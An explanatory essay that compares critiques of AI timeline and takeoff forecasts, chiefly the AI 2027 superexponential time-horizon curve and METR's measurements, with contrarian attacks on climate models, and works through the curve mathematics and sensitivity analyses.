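# Critiques of AI takeoff models compared with contrarian attacks on climate models

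## What the two kinds of model are and what their critics attack

Forecasters use models of AI progress to estimate when AI systems will take over AI research and how fast the technology would improve after that. A handful of researchers have published such models since 2020. Others have publicly criticized the models' curves, data, code and assumed feedback loops, and some people on each side of the dispute compare this criticism to the long campaign against climate models. The comparison raises the question of how an outsider can tell whether criticism of a forecasting model is a normal part of science or an attempt to spread doubt.

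A climate contrarian is a public critic who rejects or minimises the main findings of climate science. The term does not imply a particular motive. Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that somebody promotes to delay action or protect an interest, as tobacco companies did with the evidence on smoking. This definition depends on purpose, so knowing whether a critic is paid or sincere does not settle whether the criticism is correct.

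The AI forecasts use two kinds of model. A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated capability. Its inputs are a measure of what AI can do now, a rate of improvement and a guess at the level required, and its output is a range of dates. A takeoff model estimates how fast AI will improve after that, once it does much of AI research itself. Its inputs include how much AI speeds up the research, how much computing power is available for experiments and how quickly good ideas get harder to find. The result is usually given as the time from one milestone to the next.

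### Forecasts from computing power

The older forecasts are based on comparisons with the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the brain, in operations per second, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report instead used the computation it would take to train something like a human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives her median date as 2050 for AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution.

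Cotra also had to allow for better software, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Cotra did this by converting those savings into an equivalent amount of extra hardware. Forecasters call the total "effective compute". If a company doubles the computing it puts into training, and new methods halve the amount needed for a given result, its effective compute has quadrupled. As the AI Futures Project explained in August 2026, nobody can say how much computing a new method saves without first deciding what counts as an equally capable system, so effective compute always depends on some test of capability.

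Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept the brain-based requirement and added a feedback loop. Davidson split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, more research gets done, software improves, and effective compute rises, which lets AI take over still more tasks. Davidson's settings gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do almost everything. Computing and algorithms have since advanced faster than Davidson assumed, and with the newer figures the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

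*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy. Investment buys effective compute, which determines which work tasks AI can do and how efficiently. Automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. With median settings, the model gives a date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence. Epoch lists many omissions, including the supply and quality of training data and any productivity growth from research outside AI. It calls *GATE* an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics for a model that combines a simple climate model with an economic one.

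### Time horizon

Most of the recent argument concerns forecasts built on a different measurement, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wanted a single scale to compare models as different as a 2019 text generator and a 2025 coding agent.

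One of their tasks asks for a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. The programmer receives a few examples and has to infer the conversion rules, which takes a human 56 minutes in all. An AI with a 50% time horizon of 56 minutes has an even chance of completing tasks that take humans about that long. The AI usually finishes several times faster, and the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers that misreading first in its list of questions.

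To get a horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI on every task several times and fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures:

*p* = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half, so the AI has exactly a 50% chance of success on a task whose human time equals its horizon. Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. In their data, GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days on average.

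A single time horizon doesn't show how much a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human completion times also vary. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR's scale mostly uses times from people new to the code, who are slower.

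Long tasks are the hardest to measure because someone has to pay skilled people to do them. In May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a revised measurement in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models still do worse where success depends on judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

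### From a horizon to a date

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year. Many readers missed that their median dates, by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were somewhat later.

The timeline model behind the story comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). It estimates the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Under their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. The definition does not include deciding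 which experiments are worth doing.

The simpler of their two methods is mostly arithmetic. It starts with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and doubles it every four and a half months. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a month and a half, or about 250 working hours. That is a thousand times the starting value, so reaching it takes ten doublings, or 45 months, which gives the end of 2028. Lifland guessed ten years of work, which takes a little over sixteen doublings and gives 2031.

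The simulation then adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than the public sees. It also shortens the wait to account for AI's growing help with research. In nearly half the runs, it uses a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The forecasters enter most inputs as ranges, and the simulation samples from them repeatedly to produce a spread of dates. The median was 2027 for both forecasters, although Lifland's 80% range ran to 2039. Plain doubling had given 2028 and 2031, so much of the difference comes from the two assumptions about acceleration.

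The second method starts from the date when AI would reach the top of a research-engineering test called RE-Bench. It then adds an estimated number of months for each ability still missing, such as handling very large bodies of code or working without ready-made tests. With this method, Lifland's median was 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027, and three professional forecasters' was 2032. After considering factors outside both methods, Lifland and Jurkovic gave personal medians of 2030 and 2028. Criticizing the model is therefore somewhat different from criticizing the forecast, and people often confuse the two.

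The AI Futures Model of December 2025 combines timeline and takeoff in one simulation with three stages. The first runs to the full automation of coding. The second covers what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The third follows AI as it improves itself from there. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance that it would do so in under three years. Lifland used judgement to raise these to 30% and 60%. In some runs, the process stalled until more computing power became available.

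The new model also moved the median forecast for the superhuman coder to around 2032. The AI Futures Project said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had, and that only some of the inputs rest on data, while the others are intuitive guesses. That admission is unusually candid, and critics can see from it which inputs to challenge. The forecasts have since moved back toward earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

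### How a climate model works

Climate modellers start from the conservation of mass, energy and momentum, so energy that leaves one part of the model has to go somewhere else. They divide the atmosphere and the ocean into layers of boxes, commonly around 100 kilometres across. For each box the computer stores quantities such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, or salinity and current in the ocean. It calculates what passes between neighbouring boxes over the next half hour or less, updates every box, and repeats this until it has simulated a century or more.

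Climate modellers calculate the warming from carbon dioxide using the physics of radiation, rather than by extending a past warming trend. The gas absorbs part of the heat that the surface gives off, and laboratory measurements show how much it absorbs at each wavelength. The modellers use this to calculate the effect on each layer of air.

Clouds are the main weakness of climate models, because a single cloud is far smaller than a 100-kilometre box and the model cannot simulate it directly. Modellers instead use approximate formulas to estimate the cloud in a box from conditions such as its average humidity and temperature. Some of the constants in these formulas are uncertain, and modellers tune them until the simulated climate resembles the observed one. This tuning requires judgement, and different teams make different choices. Clouds account for much of the disagreement between models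 over climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

Several dozen modelling groups around the world run the same experiments and pool the results. Scientists treat their spread as only a rough guide to the uncertainty, because some groups share code and ideas. Individual groups also run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions, to separate lasting change from chance variation in the weather.

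Climate modellers supply a scenario for future emissions, and the model projects what would happen if emissions followed that path. AI forecasts are conditional too, but forecasters were slower to state the conditions. The AI Futures Project did not settle until August 2026 that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some of its forecasters had made that assumption while its documents implied the opposite.

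### Where the two differ

The largest difference is that climate models have to obey conservation laws, and AI research has no known equivalent. If a climate simulation fails to conserve energy, the modellers know they have made a mistake, whatever temperatures it produces. A timeline model rests on fitted trends and on judgement about where they lead, so two informed people can disagree enormously without either breaking a rule. For the same quantity in the same model, Jurkovic's value was a month and a half and Lifland's was ten years, 80 times as long.

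The records also differ greatly in length. Thermometer readings cover much of the globe from the second half of the nineteenth century, and ice cores preserve air that is hundreds of thousands of years old. METR's series begins in 2019, and the trend in its first paper was based on 12 leading models. Nobody has observed a superhuman coder, so nobody can check which time horizon corresponds to one. The AI Futures Project came to see this as a huge weakness, and in August 2026 it added two other ways of estimating when coding will be fully automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

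AI forecasting is done by a few people who know one another, whereas climate science has many teams. Jurkovic co-wrote the AI 2027 timeline model, the METR paper that supplied its trend, and METR's November 2026 revision. Cotra works at METR and thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on the November essay. None of this is improper in a young field, and the models' code is open to inspection. But it means that agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of climate models.

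Most of the important climate observations and model results are in public archives, but much of the best evidence on AI research belongs to competing companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which did much to shift the latest forecasts, was published with a majority of its most informative evidence redacted, because Anthropic feared that the details could help other developers. A reader who withholds judgement on evidence that is partly hidden is in a different position from one who ignores a public temperature record.

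### What the critics attack

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, is the most detailed attack on the AI 2027 timeline model. It argues that the model's basic structure has little justification, that its authors hardly tested it against data, and that the write-up misdescribes parts of the code. Lifland read the draft for factual errors, disagreed on method, accepted some of the points and promised changes. Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a bug in their model that had overstated the effect of early AI help and shifted the median by about nine months.

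Other critics question the measurements behind the simulation rather than the simulation itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to applying test results to real work. By Naam's figures, extrapolated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own research and 41 times as long as the one Google observes.

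Climate contrarians have raised nearly all of these objections. They have said that modellers tune their models to fit, that the record is too short or starts in a convenient year, that the simulations fail to reproduce past temperatures and that the feedbacks are too strong. The wording of an objection therefore doesn't show how strong it is, and each one has to be checked against the model it concerns. The objection that the record is too short is serious for a trend that began in 2019 and much weaker for global temperature. titotal begins with the growth curves and finds fairly small faults in the exponential curve and much larger ones in the superexponential curve.

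## The superexponential curve in AI 2027 and the objection that it fixes the answer

The larger faults that titotal found come from one entry in Lifland and Jurkovic's table of inputs to their timeline model. They wrote that if growth in the time horizon is superexponential, "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". Lifland gave this case a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%. Both put 10% on doublings that get slower and the rest on doublings that take constant time. The write-up had no equation for the curve, so titotal worked one out. Under that equation, the horizon becomes infinite within a few years, however short it is today.

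### Deriving the curve

Write *T*₀ for the time the first doubling takes, and α for the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The second doubling then takes *T*₀(1 − α), the third takes *T*₀(1 − α)², and so on. Adding up the first *n* of them gives a geometric series:

time for *n* doublings = *T*₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

To find the horizon at a time *t*, set this sum equal to *t* and solve for *n*. After *n* doublings the horizon is 2ⁿ times its starting value *H*₀, so

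*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − α*t*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative because 1 − α is less than one, which makes its logarithm negative. The term in the first brackets starts at one and falls steadily to zero at *t* = *T*₀/α. A number close to zero raised to a negative power is very large, so the horizon grows as the term shrinks and becomes infinite when the term reaches zero.

With the forecasters' starting horizon of 15 minutes, first doubling time of 4.5 months and α of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, at the end of 2028. The first three doublings take 4.5, 4.05 and about 3.6 months, and the tenth takes about 1.7. Any number of doublings takes no more than 45 months in total, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. The formula gives meaningless results beyond that date. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon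 in 2030, the answer was a complex number, which cannot be a length of time.

The table gives the months needed to get from various starting horizons to Jurkovic's required horizon of a month and a half and to Lifland's of ten years. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours, as the model does, and leaves out the simulation's other adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Plain doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
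|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.5 months | 27 | 21 |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 milliseconds | 1.5 months | 116 | 42 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

The superexponential curve also hides most of the disagreement between the two forecasters. The gap between their requirements makes a difference of 28 months under plain doubling but only eight months under this curve.

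### Why the starting point hardly matters

Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, so an AI starting there needs about 36 more doublings. With exponential growth, each doubling takes four and a half months, and the extra 36 add more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve, the extra doublings come at the end, where they are shortest. The last takes just over a day, and all 36 add about 15 months.

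titotal credits a Reddit user with trying this on the simulation itself. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The two results fit together. Slightly less than half the runs used the superexponential curve, and they finished early regardless. The other runs had dozens of slow doublings to complete, and the median fell among the fastest of those. So the curve fixed the most likely date and the early part of the range, while the median could still move if the starting point was absurd enough.

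Lifland at first defended the result by arguing that medians of 2027 and 2035 are very different. He later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low, and said that the forecasters had in effect tied the curve's settings to the early 2025 horizon. In the AI Futures Project's full response, published in late 2025, he argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. He reasoned that how easy each doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is, so the whole curve should shift to later dates.

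This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, which applies the 2025 doubling time to an AI that could do almost nothing. Extending the published curve back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds gives a doubling time of about 16 years at that point, and an AI starting there would need roughly 160 years to reach a horizon of a month and a half. But the answer also shows that the forecast depends little on the measured horizon and almost entirely on *T*₀ and α.

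A model can be sound even if its results barely depend on the starting point. Climate model runs that begin from slightly different weather still warm by similar amounts, because the long-run result depends on the added carbon dioxide and the conservation of energy. In the AI 2027 curve, the long-run result depends on two numbers. The forecasters could measure one only roughly and had no way to measure the other. Their 80% range for the first doubling was 2.5 to 9 months, which alone moves the date when the horizon becomes infinite from 25 months away to 90.

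### What the critics wanted to see

The forecasters fixed α at 10% in every run instead of giving it a range. In June 2025, titotal objected that they had not explained this choice, even though α was among the most influential inputs in the model. The arithmetic supports the point about influence. With Jurkovic's requirement, an α of 5% gives 36 months, the published 10% gives 29, and 20% gives 20. Lifland told Daniel Filan in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the choice had been crude and that 0.9, the ratio between successive doublings, had seemed roughly reasonable.

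Leaving out a range for α had little effect on the median, though. In an update dated 7 May 2025 and made public in June, Lifland had already added uncertainty about α to his and Jurkovic's forecast, and his median moved by only one month. A range around the old value moves some runs earlier and others later, and these shifts largely cancel at the median. The central value matters much more, and Lifland offered no new evidence for it in the update.

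Peter Johnson, who ran the model's code within weeks of its release, argued that the headline date is determined by the superexponential curve together with a multiplier for AI's help with research. The multiplier applies even to the runs labelled exponential. Johnson argued that current ability, the ability required and the supply of computing power make no meaningful difference to the date. In Johnson's view, a forecaster who had varied the inputs one at a time would have noticed this and put it at the front of the write-up. Johnson wanted the forecasters to run such perturbation tests and publish them.

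As the table shows, Johnson was right about the current horizon and mostly right about the required one. The claim that nothing else matters goes too far, since the first doubling time moves the date in direct proportion. The claim also fits one of the two forecasting methods much better than the other. In the method that adds separate estimates for each missing ability, AI only has to reach a horizon of about half a month, and those estimates cover the rest. titotal, who thought that method worse overall, found that the probability of a superexponential curve had little effect on its results. Lifland gave that method more weight than the simpler one.

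The forecasters largely conceded the objection when it was published. Lifland agreed that the write-up should have made the possibility and importance of superexponential growth more prominent, perhaps in the summary, and said he had not meant to hide it. He also doubted that more testing would have changed the broad conclusion that a superhuman coder by 2027 was plausible, but Johnson disputed this. The May update included the tests, with graphs of the forecast with the curve, the research multiplier, or both removed. Lifland credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of the update's changes, which together moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to February 2029. He and Kokotajlo later wrote that without the curve, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but still more than 10% likely.

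### The recent speedup

Johnson also charged that the forecasters had counted one piece of evidence twice. METR had found that horizons doubled about every three and a half months from 2024, compared with seven months over the whole period since 2019. Lifland and Jurkovic gave this speedup as their empirical reason for a superexponential curve. But they had already assumed in their model that AI was making research faster, which would also shorten the recent doublings. If faster research explains the speedup, the speedup cannot also show that longer horizons are inherently easier to double. Lifland replied that the two effects are separate and that both could be real.

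They can both be real, but using one observation as full evidence for both counts it twice. How much this matters depends on the size of the research effect. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, and the forecasters treated algorithms as about half of all progress. An effect of that size could not have halved the doubling time. The double counting was therefore small on the forecasters' stated numbers, although the bug they later disclosed implied a larger past effect than they intended.

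The speedup was also weak evidence for this curve because other patterns of growth could explain it. titotal pointed out that growth might have switched to a faster constant rate, or that companies might have had a one-time gain from starting to train their models for long tasks. Later data have strengthened the evidence for the speedup itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports METR's updated doubling times as 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023, with 95% ranges that come close to overlapping but don't. But a single switch from one steady rate to another would produce the same two numbers.

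Part of the speedup may also come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes falls within that range. Its successors could reach the 30-minute end with a modest improvement in ability, which would look like a burst of progress on a plot of time horizons.

The forecasters also argued that a superexponential trend was more likely because companies now release models sooner after training them. They cited a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 and one month for Grok 3. titotal showed that the shorter delay is evidence against such a trend. If the older models sat unreleased for longer, they existed earlier than the graph suggests, so the improvement from them to newer models took more time. The forecasters agreed to remove the argument. In their full response, they also agreed that the recent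 speedup is not strong evidence, and said they relied more on conceptual reasons.

### Whether the horizon must become infinite

One of those reasons is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for it. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals always stays finite, so if such an AI arrives after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

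The argument works only if an AI that is better than humans must have an infinite horizon. Under METR's definition it need not, because the horizon is set at a 50% success rate for the AI, whatever the human success rate is. An AI that completed 40% of thousand-hour tasks, when skilled people completed 10%, would be far better than they are but would still have a 50% horizon below a thousand hours. Filan made the related point in the AXRP interview that, because METR times only successful attempts, a task that only one person in 10,000 can do in an hour still counts as a one-hour task. The forecasters had conceded much of this in the original forecast, where they wrote that it was unclear whether horizons would ever become infinite. titotal observed that the argument was the only one for a curve that runs to infinity, and that the forecasters had not been willing to endorse it.

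They did endorse it later, after making the definition explicit. The full response defines a task's length as the time a successful human takes, so an AI with an infinite horizon only has to complete whatever humans can complete, often enough and at reasonable speed and cost. titotal had read an infinite horizon literally, as a task that takes a person forever, and this definition avoids that problem. Lifland then considered how a superhuman AI's success rate might change as tasks get longer. It might rise, fall but level off above 80%, or keep falling below 80%. The horizon is finite only in the last case, which he thought less likely but did not dismiss.

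He supported this with a thought experiment about human coders running at 100 times normal speed, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If a single attempt succeeds only 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, which is above the threshold. Lifland noted that the coders would have to be able to tell when they had succeeded. That is hard in long projects, where people often cannot tell for months whether a decision was right.

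Even if the horizon becomes infinite one day, growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then, so we can infer very little about the next few years. Lifland accepts that possibility but thinks a gradual change is more likely. In the AXRP interview, he said an early sign would be that success rates fall less steeply as tasks get longer, because AI is getting better at sustained work. He added that this did not seem to be happening yet. Nguyen and Fithian's results are consistent with that. On 11 of their 12 measures, fitting one common slope to all 26 AI systems predicted held-out results better than fitting a separate slope to each. If newer systems had much flatter slopes than older ones, separate slopes should have helped, although with limited data the separate estimates may have been too noisy.

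### Whether long tasks get easier to double

The other conceptual reason applies sooner. Very short tasks require many unrelated pieces of knowledge, but as tasks get longer they depend more on planning, dividing the work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Someone who can manage a project for 1,000 years has most of the skills to manage one for 2,000. The full response describes long work as a repeated loop of choosing a subtask, attempting it, and either moving on or revising the plan. Improving any of those skills helps each time through the loop and in many kinds of project, so Lifland expects progress on long tasks to come more suddenly.

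The original forecast suggested that going from one week to one year might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. Each span is nearly six doublings, and 0.9 multiplied by itself six times is 0.53, so titotal agreed that the arithmetic matches the 10% rule but doubted the premise. An amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, whereas a year's job needs someone with years of experience. AI systems also learn from enormous numbers of examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects. The forecasters had themselves written that the pattern might not carry over from people to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

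The best available test of the premise is Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. If each doubling of task length added less difficulty than the one before, the curve would level off for long tasks. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, it is close to a straight line, so each doubling adds about the same difficulty. But METR's tasks ended at around 30 hours, and Lifland expects the effect to become substantial somewhere between weeks and months. The data therefore don't support the premise, but they can't refute it for tasks of that length.

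Some support comes from software tasks whose results are easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that AI is already well into superexponential growth on these tasks. An AI that keeps testing its work can keep finding and fixing its mistakes, so the length of the task matters much less. On many other tasks, according to the same article, AI still has somewhat poor judgement and trouble recognising its own errors. The argument from shared skills therefore looks strongest where a computer can do the checking, but a superhuman coder also has to do the coding that is harder to check.

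If the effect begins only at long horizons, a curve that starts accelerating at 15 minutes is the wrong shape. Lifland found this when he wrote down how hard he thought various doublings were, then checked what his answers implied. The curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. The May 2025 update had already partly fixed this. In a quarter of its runs the superexponential growth began at once, in 10% the doublings got slower, and in the rest the acceleration began at a longer horizon. That change added five months to the median. titotal found the delayed curve bizarre, because the recent speedup could hardly support a model in which the acceleration had not yet begun. The objection is correct, but the delay does follow from the argument about shared skills, and by then the case for superexponential growth relied mostly on that argument.

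### Using the curve over a short range

Another defence is that the infinity is unrealistic but harmless. Engineers often use formulas that fail outside a certain range, and the forecasters needed this one only until AI reached the required horizon. titotal raised this defence on their behalf and agreed that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a useful approximation, but wanted strong evidence that this one works in the range where the forecasters used it.

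That range extends close to the point where the curve breaks down. The curve becomes infinite at 45 months. It reaches Jurkovic's requirement at 29 months, when the doubling time has dropped from four and a half months to about seven weeks, and Lifland's at 37 months, when the doubling time is about 25 days. Four months later it reaches 1,200 years, the top of Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon. The defence is therefore reasonable for Jurkovic's median but poor for Lifland's, because most of the curve's speed in its last part comes from the approach to infinity.

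*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a reason to expect any such curve to fail before it reaches infinity. It considers self-improving AI whose growth speeds up as machines take over from human researchers, then settles at a faster but steady exponential rate, because even machines need some minimum time to produce the next generation. A purely superexponential formula can fit only the phase in which the growth rate is still climbing quickly. The paper's argument concerns research feedback, which the AI 2027 model handles separately, but the difficulty is similar. A good fit early in that phase would not show when the phase ends.

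### More weight on a less definite curve

The forecasters concluded in their full response that superexponential growth should have had more weight than Lifland's original 45%, and by August 2026 he put it at about 90% in the AXRP interview. The two percentages refer to different things, so the increase is not necessarily a flat rejection of the criticism. The 45% was for a curve with an α of exactly 10%. The 90% covers every degree of acceleration, including an α of 1%, which Lifland mentioned as a case where the effect hardly has time to build up. On the original figures, an α of 1% would bring Jurkovic's superhuman coder forward from 45 months to 43.

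The value of α still matters a great deal. In the December 2025 model, Lifland's median for α was 8%, applied to effective compute instead of calendar time. One reader who set it to zero found that full automation of coding moved to 2042. In the interview, Filan asked whether someone with other intuitions could fit the past data equally well and place the infinite horizon in 2045. With a first doubling of four and a half months, an α of just under 2% gives that date. Lifland replied that forecasts would unavoidably depend on people's intuitions until there was a trend that more people agreed how to extrapolate.

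## Choosing among curves and data points when the record is short

When titotal published the critique in June 2025, METR's trend had 11 data points. Many curves pass close to those points, and their forecasts for the next five years can differ wildly. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is compatible with several theories and gives no way to choose among them.

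### Two fits to the same points

To demonstrate the problem, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. One is the superexponential curve from AI 2027, without the extra speed from AI's help with research. At its best fit, the horizon is 9.5 minutes in early 2025, the first doubling takes 4.6 months, and each doubling is 8.4% shorter than the one before. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", starts from the same 9.5 minutes and adds a squared term to ordinary exponential growth. After *t* years, the number of doublings is

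*n* = 2.17*t* + 0.1*t*²

Growth speeds up on this curve too, but each year adds only a fifth of a doubling more than the year before, and the horizon is always finite. The table gives the horizons implied by the two sets of fitted numbers, again counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

| Years from early 2025 | Superexponential fit | Quadexp fit |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
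| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| +1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| +2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| +3 | 4 months | 27 hours |
| +4 | 800 years | 5 weeks |

Over the six years of data, the two curves never differ by more than 15%. Four years later, one gives 800 years of work and the other gives five weeks. About seven months after that, still before 2030, the first curve becomes infinite and the second has reached four months.

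Another year of measurements would hardly have helped distinguish the curves. They would still be less than a factor of 1.5 apart, and METR's uncertainty about a single model is often a factor of two in either direction. The gap becomes clear during the second year, but before the end of the third, the faster curve reaches the time horizon of a month and a half that Jurkovic required for a superhuman coder. Anyone who waits for enough data to tell the curves apart may be able to do so only shortly before that point.

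In its first paper, METR compared some curves and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also runs to infinity at a fixed date. That counts against very strong acceleration in the past, but it doesn't rule out the two curves above, which bend only slightly over the measured years. Adding a parameter to an exponential can't worsen its best fit, so a good fit is poor evidence that the extra bend is real. For this reason, titotal agreed with METR's decision to stop at the exponential, and objected that the simpler AI 2027 method had about nine parameters and the other method about five more.

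The forecasters answered that if they left out an influential factor, they would only have to adjust for it by intuition afterwards. They also set most of the nine numbers by judgement instead of fitting them all to the 11 data points, so they did not overfit the data in the usual sense. But this means we can't use the 11 points to check whether those judgements are wrong.

### Six stories about the same record

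titotal then drew six curves, each with a story to justify it, and read off when each one reaches the two forecasters' requirements.

| Curve | Its story | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling is 20% shorter, and the earliest points are too small to count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 | The published superexponential curve with Jurkovic's inputs and AI's help with research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
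| New normal | The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues, and older points belong to an earlier trend | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Progress has been speeding up slowly all along | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The average pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Recent progress runs out and the horizon levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these and did not consider them equally likely. In several of them, the choice of curve depends on a reason for ignoring some of the data. A forecaster who thinks the old points reflect an outdated way of training AI gets the third story, and one who thinks they are as good as the new ones gets the fifth. Both reasons are respectable.

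The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog. They took it as a reason to write more scenarios, whereas titotal wanted people to make plans that don't depend on any forecast. But the six curves don't support confidence that superhuman coders are far away. Five of the six reach that point within ten years, because they share the assumptions that progress continues and that the time horizon measures the right thing.

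### Fitting a ceiling

The last story uses a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling:

*H*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the date when the curve is halfway up. Long before that date, the formula is almost exactly *L* × e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)), so doubling *L* and moving *t*₀ later by one doubling time leaves the early part of the curve unchanged. Data from that part show how fast the horizon is growing, but a ceiling of 10 hours fits them about as well as one of 10,000. METR decided against fitting a logistic partly for this reason and partly because it saw no sign of a slowdown. The 10 hours in the last story were arbitrary, as titotal said.

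Lifland and Jurkovic faced the same difficulty with RE-Bench, the starting point of their second method. They took a score of 1.5 as the best human performance and fitted a logistic curve to past AI scores, assuming a ceiling of 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out close to the scores AI had already reached. That would mean AI never reaches 1.5, which titotal didn't believe either.

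The forecasters had reported that the ceiling made little difference, since moving it by 0.25 shifted the date by about half a year. But they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the score the forecast required. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached that score. They defended their choice of ceiling as a judgement about the highest achievable score, drawn from METR's estimates and human results on the test. That is a better basis than the bend in a few early scores, but it means they assumed AI would pass the best humans and used the data only to estimate when.

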